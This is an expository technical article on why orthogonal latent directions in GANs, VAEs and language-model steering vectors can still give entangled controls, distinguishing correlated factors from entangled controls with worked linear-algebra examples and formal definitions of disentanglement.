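# Entanglement and correlation in learned representations: why orthogonal latent directions can fail to give independent controls

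## Latent spaces, generators and control directions

StyleGAN is a neural network that generates photographs of people who do not exist. A user can make a face look older by moving the network's internal numbers in a fixed direction. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) found in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* that this also adds eyeglasses, even though the "older" direction is nearly perpendicular to the one they had found for eyeglasses.

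StyleGAN is a generative model, a program that turns a vector of numbers into an output such as an image or text. The vector is called the latent code, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. The generator g is the function that maps a code z to its output, the image g(z). In the face models that Shen and colleagues studied, a code has 512 numbers and an image has 1024 by 1024 pixels. Moving in a straight line from one code to another changes the face gradually, which is why people can edit an image by changing its code.

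A factor of variation is a property that differs across the data, such as age, pose or expression in faces. To study one, a researcher needs an attribute score, which is a number that measures how strongly an output shows the factor. The score can come from a classifier, a human judge or a label. Shen and colleagues trained an image classifier on labelled photographs of celebrities and applied it to 500,000 generated faces. For text, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to grade every answer from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. These scores can be wrong. The face classifier was unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged people, so Shen and colleagues looked for their directions using only the faces with the highest and lowest scores.

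A control direction is a vector v added to the code z to change one attribute. The edited code is z + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. A read-out direction is a vector used to predict an attribute score from the code. People often use the same vector for both purposes, but it does not always suit both.

### Three kinds of model

A variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, consists of two networks. The encoder maps an image to a probability distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and reconstructs the image approximately. Training reduces the reconstruction error while pulling the encoder's distributions towards a fixed one, the prior, which is normally a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. To make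 a new image, one runs the decoder, which is the generator here, on a code drawn from the prior.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random codes, normally drawn from a standard Gaussian, into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Training continues until the generated images are hard to detect. StyleGAN first maps the Gaussian code, in a space named Z, to an intermediate code in a space named W, and builds the image from that. Codes in W need not follow a Gaussian or any other prescribed distribution. A basic GAN has no encoder, so anyone who wants to edit a real photograph must first search for a code that reproduces it or train an extra network to supply one.

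A language model starts from text rather than a randomly drawn code. It passes the text through a stack of layers, and between layers it holds a vector of activations for each token (a word or a piece of one). That vector can serve as the latent code, with the layers after it as the generator. A steering vector is a control direction added to these activations while the model runs. Ong and colleagues added theirs at layer 16 of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, at every token of the prompt and the answer. The activations depend on the prompt and on what the model learned in training, so training shapes their distribution.

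### The mathematical tools

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) it is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24.

Longer vectors give larger inner products, so to compare directions we divide the inner product by both lengths. This gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Both a and b have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Steering vectors for a language model's tone can be far from orthogonal. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic".

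Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. For example, a = (3, 4) and c = (4, −3) are orthogonal because 12 − 12 = 0. Orthogonal vectors do not have to lie along the coordinate axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two features stored along the two axes of a plane and then rotated by 45 degrees. Every neuron now responds to both features, but their directions, roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), are still orthogonal, and rotating back recovers the original code exactly. Stretching the axes unequally, however, can make orthogonal vectors non-orthogonal. Doubling the second coordinate turns a and c into (3, 8) and (4, −6), whose inner product is −36. Whether two directions are orthogonal therefore depends on the units of the coordinates, or equivalently on the choice of inner product.

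Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together across a sample. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. Suppose four people aged 20, 30, 60 and 70 have eyeglasses scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The means are 45 and 0.5, the products of the deviations are 12.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 12.5, and the covariance is 10. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, here about 0.97. For a vector of many quantities, the covariance matrix Σ holds the covariance of every pair, with the variances on its diagonal. When all the variances are equal and all the other entries are zero, the matrix is isotropic and the distribution spreads equally in every direction, as the standard Gaussian does.

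The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the generator's outputs with respect to the code. It has a row for each output and a column for each coordinate of the code, and it approximates how a small step in the code changes the outputs. For example, the toy generator g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁², z₁z₂) has a Jacobian with rows (2, 0) and (2, 1) at the code (1, 2). The first column, (2, 2), predicts that raising z₁ by 0.1 will add 0.2 to each output; the true changes are 0.21 and 0.20. At the code (3, 0) the rows are (6, 0) and (0, 3), so the same step in z₁ changes only the first output.

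### Two ways to find a control direction

The first method trains a linear classifier on labelled codes. Shen and colleagues took the 10,000 codes whose images scored highest on an attribute and the 10,000 whose images scored lowest, and used 70 per cent of them to fit a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest margin. In 512 dimensions this boundary is a hyperplane, and its normal n is the unit vector perpendicular to it. Changing a code z to z + αn moves it straight towards or across the boundary. For each of five attributes, the boundary classified more than 95 per cent of high-confidence test codes correctly. On the whole set of random codes, accuracy was lower, ranging from 75 per cent for age to 90 per cent for pose, so a flat boundary describes these attributes fairly well but not exactly.

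The second recipe, a difference of means, is the usual way to build a steering vector. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) takes a language model's mean activation on examples that show a trait and subtracts its mean activation on examples that show the opposite. If the codes (2, 1) and (4, 1) show the trait and (0, 1) and (2, 3) show its opposite, the means are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the control direction is (2, −1).

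The two recipes can give different directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a distinction from neuroimaging. The difference of means, Δ, is a "pattern", the direction in which the codes shift when the attribute changes. The weight vector of a least-squares classifier is a "filter", the direction used to detect the attribute. It is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance of the codes. The filter gives less weight to directions in which the codes vary a lot for unrelated reasons, because that variation makes the attribute harder to detect. The two directions coincide when Σ is isotropic.

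In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured the gap in image classifiers. They made pairs of images with and without a known feature, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of a skin lesion, and used the shift in activations between the two as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. The linear classifier was better at separating the groups.

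Whether two attribute directions are orthogonal can depend on the method used to find them, even with the same model and data. Suppose the codes have variance 1 in the first coordinate, variance 4 in the second and no covariance between them, and suppose two attributes have perpendicular mean differences, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The least-squares classifiers for these attributes have weights proportional to (1, 0.25) and (1, −0.25), which are only 28 degrees apart. This discrepancy mostly disappears in the Gaussian input space of a GAN, where the covariance is isotropic by construction. Isotropy is not guaranteed in StyleGAN's W space or a language model's activations.

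### Why people want independent controls

Image editing needs independent controls because someone who asks for an older face wants the same person, older. Interpretation needs independence too. One common test of what a network relies on takes the derivative of its output along a concept's direction. If that direction also carries an unrelated signal, the test wrongly attributes the signal's influence to the concept. Pahde and colleagues developed their method partly for this test.

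Steering a language model can have side effects. Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of a model acting as a therapist, which should be warm without being sycophantic (agreeing with whatever the patient says). When they steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy, its sycophancy score fell from 85.0 to 46.0, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. This is expected because the two vectors point in similar directions. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes a subtler distinction between giving way to a user who has offered no support and changing an answer for a good reason. A control that suppresses the first may also weaken the second, making the model stubborn.

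### Why perpendicular is expected to mean independent

The expectation that orthogonal directions give independent controls comes partly from simple geometry. If n₁ and n₂ are orthogonal, moving z along n₁ does not change the inner product of z with n₂. Anyone who assumes that this inner product measures the amount of attribute 2 in the output will conclude that attribute 2 has not changed.

Shen and colleagues assumed that each attribute score is proportional to the inner product of the code z with that attribute's normal, so s₁ = λ₁(n₁·z) and s₂ = λ₂(n₂·z), where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. For codes from a standard Gaussian, the covariance of the two scores is λ₁λ₂(n₁·n₂), which is zero exactly when the normals are orthogonal. They concluded that orthogonality is the condition for disentangled attributes, and that n₁·n₂ measures the entanglement. The algebra is correct, but the proportionality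 is an assumption about the generator, and the lower accuracy on random codes is a reason to treat it as approximate.

Other research examines what individual directions inside a network represent. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When most features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon, 72 degrees between neighbours. As *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) recounts, Elhage and colleagues call a nonzero inner product between feature directions "interference". This usage makes it easy to read a zero inner product as the absence of any interaction.

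The same research popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. An influential version by Park and colleagues holds that concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions under a specially chosen "causal" inner product, which replaces the ordinary one. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), steering should be stable and lossless in this idealised setting. The measured right angles are weaker support than they look, because later work cited by Lee and colleagues shows that even random concepts come out nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically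 about 1/√d, or 0.04 for a face code of 512 numbers, so two directions unrelated to the attributes in question should also have a cosine near zero.

As recently as October 2026, Ogasawara and colleagues wrote that vectors for unrelated concepts are probably close to orthogonal, and that steering with one should therefore have little effect on the other. When two unit vectors n₁ and n₂ do overlap, a common remedy is to subtract the overlap by replacing n₁ with n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂. For example, if n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and n₂ = (1, 0), the inner product is 0.6 and the new direction is (0, 0.8), which is at a right angle to n₂. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) applied this subtraction at every layer of a language model, and the corrected vector could still bring out the behaviour whose direction had been subtracted.

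## Correlated factors and entangled controls are different properties

Factors can be correlated without their controls being entangled, and the reverse is also possible. Age and eyeglasses, for example, tend to occur together in photographs of people. This correlation is a property of the image collection and doesn't depend on a generator. Controls are entangled when moving one also changes another factor, as when the "older" direction adds eyeglasses to a face that had none.

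In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) call factors correlated when their joint distribution is not the product of their separate distributions. In their example, tall people usually have long feet, partly because age and sex affect both height and foot length, but anyone can imagine a tall person with small feet. This definition is broader than nonzero covariance. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero covariance, although x determines x². The two definitions agree for jointly Gaussian variables.

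### The cross-effect matrix

Suppose an editor has n attributes with scores s₁ to sₙ, and a control direction v₁ to vₙ for each. The cross-effect matrix K holds the rate at which each score changes as the code moves along each direction:

K_ij = the derivative of s_i(g(z + αv_j)) with respect to α, at α = 0.

Column j shows how control j affects each score, and row i shows how each control affects score i. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the off-diagonal entries are the cross-effects. The controls are disentangled when every cross-effect is zero.

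K describes small moves from one particular code, and its entries can differ at other codes. In the toy generator (z₁², z₁z₂), if the outputs are the scores and the coordinate axes are the controls, K is the Jacobian. The first control then has a cross-effect on the second score at (1, 2) but none at (3, 0). Calling controls disentangled is therefore a claim about all the codes an editor might use.

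K does not depend on how often each code occurs, but the correlation between scores does. If the scores are linear in the code, s = Kz, their covariance matrix is KΣKᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the codes. Scores can be correlated because the generator mixes the latents or because the latents themselves are correlated.

### Four combinations

The table gives a small linear model for each combination. In every row, each latent is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and the controls are the coordinate axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal.

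| Model | Latents | Scores | Rows of K | Correlation of scores | Average s₂ in samples where s₁ = 1 | Change in s₂ when control 1 raises s₁ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | independent | s₁ = z₁; s₂ = z₂ | (1, 0); (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlated only | correlation 0.6 | s₁ = z₁; s₂ = z₂ | (1, 0); (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Entangled only | independent | s₁ = 0.707z₁ − 0.707z₂; s₂ = 0.707z₁ + 0.707z₂ | (0.707, −0.707); (0.707, 0.707) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
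| Both | independent | s₁ = z₁; s₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ | (1, 0); (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the correlated-only model, foot length and height behave as one would like. In its samples, people whose feet are one unit longer than average are 0.6 units taller than average, but raising z₁ by one lengthens the feet without changing height.

In the entangled-only model, the generator rotates the latents by 45 degrees. Raising z₁ by one raises both scores by 0.707, and raising z₂ by one lowers s₁ and raises s₂ by the same amount. The covariance of the scores is 0.707·0.707 − 0.707·0.707 = 0, so the attributes would look unrelated to someone who saw only samples. The entanglement comes from using z₁ and z₂ as the controls. Moving one unit along (0.707, −0.707) raises s₁ by one and leaves s₂ unchanged, while moving one unit along (0.707, 0.707) raises s₂ by one and leaves s₁ unchanged. These two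 directions are also orthogonal, so the same latent space contains both an entangled orthogonal pair and one that gives independent controls.

This happens in trained models. In *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment*, Hristov trained a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight β on the pull towards the prior, on images of a single ellipse at any of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. With β = 1, moving along either of the two most informative latent axes shifted the ellipse both horizontally and vertically, while two rotated directions each controlled only one of these movements. The code was often rotated like this across ten runs, though the axes lined up with the two positions more consistently with β = 10.

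The model with both properties and the correlated-only model have exactly the same distribution of scores, with a variance of one for each score and a correlation of 0.6. They can't be distinguished from any number of samples, only by moving a control. The entangled-only model and the model with neither property also share a distribution, so distinguishing them requires moving a control too.

Träuble and colleagues studied a case with both correlated factors and entangled controls. They trained 180 variational autoencoders on synthetic pictures of an object in a room, chosen so that the object's size and the viewing angle were strongly correlated. Even in the model with the best score on a common disentanglement metric, two latent coordinates each changed size and angle together. One followed the main line of the correlation, and the other ran locally perpendicular to it. They also proved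 that a model with an independent prior must be entangled to fit correlated data perfectly.

A learner that merges foot length and height into one "size" number fits such data well, but Träuble and colleagues argue for keeping them separate because the correlation may not hold in the next population, for instance one of a different age. People may also want to generate unusual combinations. And when a decision has to be fair with respect to a protected attribute such as sex, a code that mixes this attribute with others is a problem.

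The two properties are easy to confuse because they agree in the linear model that Shen, Gu and colleagues assumed for faces. In that model, the cross-effect of the first control on the second score is λ₂(n₁·n₂), which is zero exactly when the covariance of the two scores is zero. This agreement depends on isotropic codes and on using each read-out direction as the control. The correlated-only model's codes are not isotropic, and the entangled-only model uses the axes as controls, although its read-out directions are (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707).

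### What the formal definitions require

Disentanglement has no widely accepted definition, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues noted in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). The best-known candidate requires one code dimension per factor, so changing a single coordinate changes a single factor and leaves the others alone. K must then be diagonal, up to the order of the coordinates, if the controls are the coordinate axes.

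Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, credit this rule to a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, *Representation Learning* (2012). The review itself is less strict. It recommends separating as many factors as possible while discarding little information, and says some factors, such as an object's position in space, are likely to need a group of numbers. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes a code from which a transformation can predict the factors, ideally using only a few of the code's elements. This is a requirement on how factors are read from the code, and it doesn't specify what happens when someone changes the code.

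Locatello and colleagues state the rule in reverse, so that a change in one factor should change one part of the code. A code can satisfy the original rule but not the reversed one. If two coordinates both control only size, moving either one changes a single factor, but a change in size may alter both coordinates.

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) split disentanglement into two conditions on the generator. Suppose z₁ is meant to control size and z₂ is the rest of the code. Let e* be an ideal encoder that reads the true factors from an image, with e*₁ giving the size and e*₂ everything else.

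- Consistency: with z₁ fixed, changing the rest of the code never changes the size. Formally, E‖e*₁(g(z₁, z₂)) − e*₁(g(z₁, z₂′))‖² = 0, where z₂ and z₂′ are independent draws given the same z₁.
- Restrictiveness: changing z₁ alone changes nothing except the size. Formally, E‖e*₂(g(z₁, z₂)) − e*₂(g(z₁′, z₂))‖² = 0, where z₁ and z₁′ are independent draws given the same z₂.

A coordinate disentangles its factor when it is both consistent with that factor and restricted to it. For the linear models in the table, consistency means that the factor's row of K is zero off the diagonal, and restrictiveness means that its column is. In the model with both correlated factors and entangled controls, z₁ is consistent with s₁ because the first row is (1, 0), but it is not restricted to s₁ because the first column is (1, 0.6). z₂ is restricted to s₂ but not consistent with it. A single factor can therefore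 satisfy either condition without the other, but if all the factors satisfy one, they all satisfy the other.

Shu and colleagues also found this split in trained models. In one, a latent coordinate determined an object's colour, but moving it also changed the type of object. In another, moving a coordinate changed only the colour, but the resulting colour depended on the rest of the code. Testing the second coordinate on a single picture would not reveal this dependence.

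Correlated latents can pass both tests because the draws are conditional. In the correlated-only model, a new z₂ drawn conditional on the current z₁ still has no effect on s₁. If the correlation were perfect, redrawing one latent would never change its value, so any generator would pass. Shu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the continuous factors have a probability density.

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) gives a causal account in which disentanglement is first a property of the process that produced the data. Factors may share common causes, or confounders, but no factor may cause another. Each factor Gᵢ is a function of some confounders and its own independent noise, and the image is a function of all the factors plus noise. The paper's example is a set of 3D-printed objects, where some printers can make certain shapes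 only in certain colours. Colour and shape are then dependent, but become independent once the printer is known. Seeing that an object is red may therefore change one's guess about its shape, even though painting it red does not change its shape.

Suter and colleagues write this as p(gᵢ | do(Gⱼ ← g)) = p(gᵢ), where "do" means setting the factor from outside. In general this differs from p(gᵢ | gⱼ = g), the distribution among objects that happen to have that value. The last two columns of the table also contrast observing with intervening. In a good code, setting one factor from outside should likewise leave the code variables for the other factors unchanged. Several code variables may represent one factor, as when an angle needs both its sine and its cosine.

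Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations rather than factors. Their example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change hue, and that reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. Each kind of change forms a group, meaning that changes of that kind can be combined and undone. A code is disentangled with respect to these groups if it splits into independent subspaces, each affected by only one group. Changing the object and then encoding it must also give the same result as encoding it and then applying the matching change to the code.

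For a grid with N positions on each side and N hues, the code (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)) meets the definition. Each part is a point on its own circle, so the code uses six real numbers for three factors, and a step to the right moves only the first point. The definition also doesn't require the subspaces to line up with the coordinate axes. The entangled-only model therefore counts as disentangled under this definition, because its two rotated directions span suitable subspaces. It still fails the one-dimension rule, and its axis controls are entangled.

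The symmetry-based definition also rules out some separations that sound reasonable. The result of turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another depends on the order of the turns. Rotations about the three axes are therefore not independent groups, and no code can give each its own subspace. Rotation as a whole can still be separate from colour. Whether a code counts as disentangled also depends on the chosen groups. A code that mixes horizontal and vertical position but keeps colour apart is disentangled if position is one group, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position are separate groups.

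### Dependent factors and the banana

Some widely used definitions are based on information instead of movement. One is "modularity", which requires each code variable to capture at most one factor. Researchers often formalize this with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B and is zero when A and B are independent. An ideally modular variable has high mutual information with one factor and none with the others.

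Almudévar and Ortega illustrate the difficulty with fruit. If a code variable records that a fruit is shaped like a banana, the fruit is probably yellow, possibly green and hardly ever red, so the variable carries information about colour even if the encoder is perfect. Suppose a collection has 50 bananas, 40 yellow and 10 green, and 50 strawberries, 45 red and 5 green. Learning from the variable that a fruit is banana-shaped raises the probability that it is yellow from 40 to 80 per cent. This information can be removed only by making the variable worse at recording shape. When factors depend on each other, no variable can be both fully informative about its own factor and modular in the old sense.

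Shu and colleagues had made the same objection to definitions based on mutual information. In the correlated-only model, z₁ equals s₁ exactly, but its mutual information with s₂ is −½ log₂(1 − 0.6²), or about 0.32 bits, instead of the zero that ideal modularity requires.

Almudévar and Ortega's remedy is to condition on the variable's own factor. If Zⱼ is the code variable for factor Yᵢ, they require

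I(Zⱼ; other factors | Yᵢ) = 0.

If we already know the fruit is a banana, the probability that it is yellow is 80 per cent. The shape variable doesn't change that probability, so it passes. A variable with slightly different values for yellow and green bananas would fail. Almudévar and Ortega add similar conditions for irrelevant features such as shadows, and require each variable to contain all the image's information about its factor. They also propose a way to measure how closely a code meets these requirements.

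The conditional test measures what information a variable carries, which may not be what it controls. In the model with both properties, z₁ = s₁ passes the test, but moving z₁ also changes s₂. In contrast, z₂ = 1.25s₂ − 0.75s₁ fails because it still gives information about s₁ when s₂ is known, even though moving z₂ changes only s₂. The test detects a problem with the code as a whole, but someone using it to choose a single safe control would choose z₁ instead of z₂.

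### Should an age control also grey the hair?

Researchers disagree most about pairs of factors in which one causes the other. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) consider a set of face photographs in which the older people are mostly men and the younger people mostly women. Age and gender are therefore correlated, but neither causes the other. Age does cause grey hair. If a user asks how a woman would look had she been older, the edit should leave her gender alone, but her hair may well turn grey. Pan and Bareinboim criticise simple editing methods for changing the gender, and more careful ones because they may never turn the hair grey.

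*Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021), a survey centred on medical images, takes a similar view. Removing the heart from an image should also remove its atria and ventricles, so fully separate controls are not ideal for such factors. But a film-maker may want an old character with brown hair, and Träuble and colleagues' argument for unusual combinations applies here too.

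The model with both properties can represent either view. Let s₁ be age and s₂ be greyness, with s₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8z₂, where z₂ is everything else that affects greyness. The film-maker would treat the entry of 0.6 in K as an unwanted cross-effect, while Pan and Bareinboim would treat it as the causal effect of ageing. The film-maker can still cancel it by lowering z₂ by 0.75 for each unit increase in age.

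A code can also support both kinds of edit. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, call a code disentangled when each coordinate is a one-to-one function of its own factor, whether or not the factors cause one another. Their model, DEAR, adds a causal graph over the coordinates. To intervene on age, it sets the age coordinate, recalculates the coordinates that depend on age and then generates the image. With the numbers above, someone with average age and hair, (0, 0), becomes (1, 0) if the user moves the age coordinate alone and (1, 0.6) if the change passes through the graph. The generator's own cross-effects can be zero in both cases, because the graph changes the hair coordinate before the generator runs. DEAR needs some labelled examples and at least the causal order of the factors in advance. *CausalVAE* (2020)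 also builds a causal layer into the model.

If hair colour counts as a separate factor, the one-dimension rule and restrictiveness both require an age control to leave it unchanged. Suter and colleagues' definition does not cover age and hair colour, because it does not allow one factor to cause another. Higgins and colleagues' definition allows an age control either to change hair colour or to leave it fixed. One possible transformation ages a face with its hair colour fixed, and another ages it and adds 0.6 to its greyness. Each gives the same result before or after a change of hair dye, so each can have its own subspace. The conditional definition allows an age variable to predict grey hair but does not specify what an age control should do.

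Anyone judging an editor therefore has to decide first which off-diagonal entries should be zero. In Pan and Bareinboim's example, both views agree that the entry for gender should be zero and differ only on the entry for hair. The causal answer still does not settle how grey a particular person's hair should become. Pan and Bareinboim prove that labelled images do not in general determine how a given face would have looked, even with the causal graph. Their method instead approximates the answer while preserving the features the user asked to keep.

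## Linear models: when perpendicular directions separate attributes

Suppose that each attribute score is a linear function of the code, sᵢ = rᵢ·z, where rᵢ is the attribute's read-out direction. Moving the code by α along a control direction vⱼ changes the score from rᵢ·z to rᵢ·z + α(rᵢ·vⱼ), so the entries of the cross-effect matrix are

K_ij = rᵢ·vⱼ.

This formula does not include the inner product of two control directions, vᵢ·vⱼ. An age control leaves eyeglasses unchanged if it is orthogonal to the eyeglasses read-out, whatever its angle to the eyeglasses control.

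Perpendicular controls are therefore independent only if some constraint relates the controls to the read-outs. The simplest constraint is to use each read-out as its own control. Then K_ij = rᵢ·rⱼ, so controls that are perpendicular to each other are also perpendicular to each other's read-outs.

### The InterFaceGAN argument

In InterFaceGAN, the face-editing method of Shen and colleagues, each read-out is rᵢ = λᵢnᵢ, a positive constant times the unit normal of the attribute's boundary. When the covariance of the code is the identity matrix I, the covariance of scores i and j is rᵢᵀIrⱼ = rᵢ·rⱼ. This is also K_ij, the effect on score i of adding rⱼ to the code. The covariance matrix and the cross-effect matrix are therefore equal, and both are diagonal exactly when the normals are orthogonal. Moving along the unit normal nⱼ instead of rⱼ divides column j of K by λⱼ, which doesn't change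 which entries are zero.

Shen and colleagues first wrote that attributes whose normals are not orthogonal will "correlate". In the longer journal version, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, wrote "entangle" in the same sentence. Both words are correct in this model, but only under four assumptions:

- The scores are linear in the code, at least over the range of the edit. For a random code, n·z is a standard Gaussian, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from a boundary. An edit can go further than that, and Shen and colleagues found that such faces stop looking like the same person.
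- The covariance of the code is isotropic.
- Each control is the attribute's own read-out.
- The estimated normals are the true read-outs. If the true second normal is (0.1, 0.995) and the classifier returns (0, 1), the estimate is orthogonal to (1, 0), but moving along (1, 0) still changes the second attribute.

When two normals are not orthogonal, Shen and colleagues subtract the overlap, replacing n₁ with p = n₁ − cn₂, where c = n₁·n₂. Then n₂·p = c − c = 0, so moving along p leaves the second attribute unchanged. Moving a unit distance along p also changes the first attribute only √(1 − c²) times as much as moving along n₁, because n₁·p = 1 − c² and p has length √(1 − c²). With c = 0.6 this factor is 0.8, so the edit has to travel 1.25 times as far for the same result. With c = 0.9 it has to travel 2.3 times as far, which makes it more likely to leave the region where the linear model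 is accurate. If c = 1, p is zero and no edit is possible. In the journal version, they acknowledge that projection cannot easily separate attributes that share a subspace, but argue that this is rare in a high-dimensional space. To protect several attributes at once, one subtracts the projection of n₁ onto the space that their normals span.

The projection corrects only one of the two controls. The directions p and n₂ are orthogonal, but moving along n₂ still changes the first attribute in proportion to c. The normals describe how the generator responds, so choosing a different control does not change them, although Shen and colleagues describe the step as making them orthogonal. Keeping the first attribute fixed while changing the second requires another corrected control, q = n₂ − cn₁. The cosine between p and q is −c, so these two independent controls are perpendicular only if the normals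 already were.

### Mean differences inherit the data's correlation

When the code's variances are unequal, the difference of means Δ, used as a control direction, is generally not parallel to the read-out direction r. For a Gaussian code with covariance Σ, r is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, as with the least-squares classifier earlier, so Δ is proportional to Σr rather than r.

In the earlier example, the codes have variances 1 and 4, so Σ = diag(1, 4). If we scale the read-outs to r₁ = (4, 1) and r₂ = (4, −1), the mean differences Σr₁ = (4, 4) and Σr₂ = (4, −4) are orthogonal. But moving along (4, 4) to change the first attribute changes its score by 4·4 + 1·4 = 20 and the second attribute's score by 4·4 − 1·4 = 12. Each unit of intended change in the first score therefore changes the second by 0.6.

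This spillover equals the correlation of the scores. Their covariance is 4·4·1 + 1·(−1)·4 = 12 and each has variance 20, so the correlation is 12/20 = 0.6. In general, the controls vⱼ = Σrⱼ give

K_ij = rᵢᵀΣrⱼ = Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ).

Dividing the cross-effect by the intended effect K_jj gives Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)/Var(sⱼ), the slope of the regression line that predicts score i from score j. The slope equals the correlation when the two variances are equal. A mean-difference control for age therefore raises the "eyeglasses" score by as much as the regression predicts for the same increase in the age score, so a correlation in the sample becomes an effect of the edit. Checking whether the controls are orthogonal does not detect this effect, because their inner product is rᵢᵀΣ²rⱼ, while the cross-effect is rᵢᵀΣrⱼ. In the example, the inner product is 16 − 16 = 0, although the cross-effect is 12.

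A similar result holds for nonlinear scores. Bai and Duan (2019), in *Tuning-Free Disentanglement via Projection*, use Stein's identity, which gives Cov(z, f(z)) = Σ E[∇f(z)] for a Gaussian code z with covariance Σ and a differentiable score f. A direction estimated from the covariance between codes and scores is therefore the average gradient multiplied by Σ. This includes the difference of means, which is proportional to the covariance between the code and a yes/no label.

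Bai and Duan instead use the identity to argue that uncorrelated latent coordinates guarantee "maximal disentanglement". Their measure holds coordinate zₖ constant in the decoder's input and takes the covariance between the original zₖ and the resulting output. This removes zₖ's own effect on the output, which is what a user moving zₖ cares about. The entangled-only model in the previous section has independent latents, so it scores zero on this measure even though each of its axes moves both attributes. Their trained model did separate a chair's rotation from the height of its backrest, which a standard variational autoencoder mixed. But the theorem applies to almost any decoder, so it cannot explain why this model separated them.

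A control learned from real data could inherit many correlations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as things that a difference of means can pick up, and warns that some imbalance can remain even in a deliberately balanced dataset. The paper therefore projects the direction onto a subspace that keeps the target's own variation and suppresses variation shared with other classes. In photographs of celebrities, high cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth often occur together, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that their concept vectors are very similar. It proposes a training penalty on concept vectors that are not orthogonal. Such a penalty would not change (4, 4) and (4, −4), which are already orthogonal, so their spillover would remain.

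Using the read-outs as controls would not help in this example, because moving along (4, 1) changes the scores by 17 and 15, a spillover of 0.88. Experiments on language models also favour the mean difference over the best read-out. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from one close to the best linear detector of a concept to the mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and scaled each direction to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best detector was not the best steering direction, and steering worked better closer to the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or vanished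 when the texts used for detection and steering matched. The experiment measured general disruption rather than the effect on a second named attribute, so a mean difference could perform best in this comparison and still change a correlated attribute.

### The dual basis

If the read-outs are known, one can solve for independent controls directly. Each control should change its own score by one and every other score by zero:

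rᵢ·vⱼ = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise.

Vectors that satisfy these equations form a dual basis to the read-outs. If the read-outs are the columns of a matrix R and the vectors are the columns of V, the condition is RᵀV = I, and the shortest solution is V = R(RᵀR)⁻¹. This solution exists whenever no read-out is a linear combination of the others. It does not depend on the covariance of the codes, so correlation in the data does not affect it.

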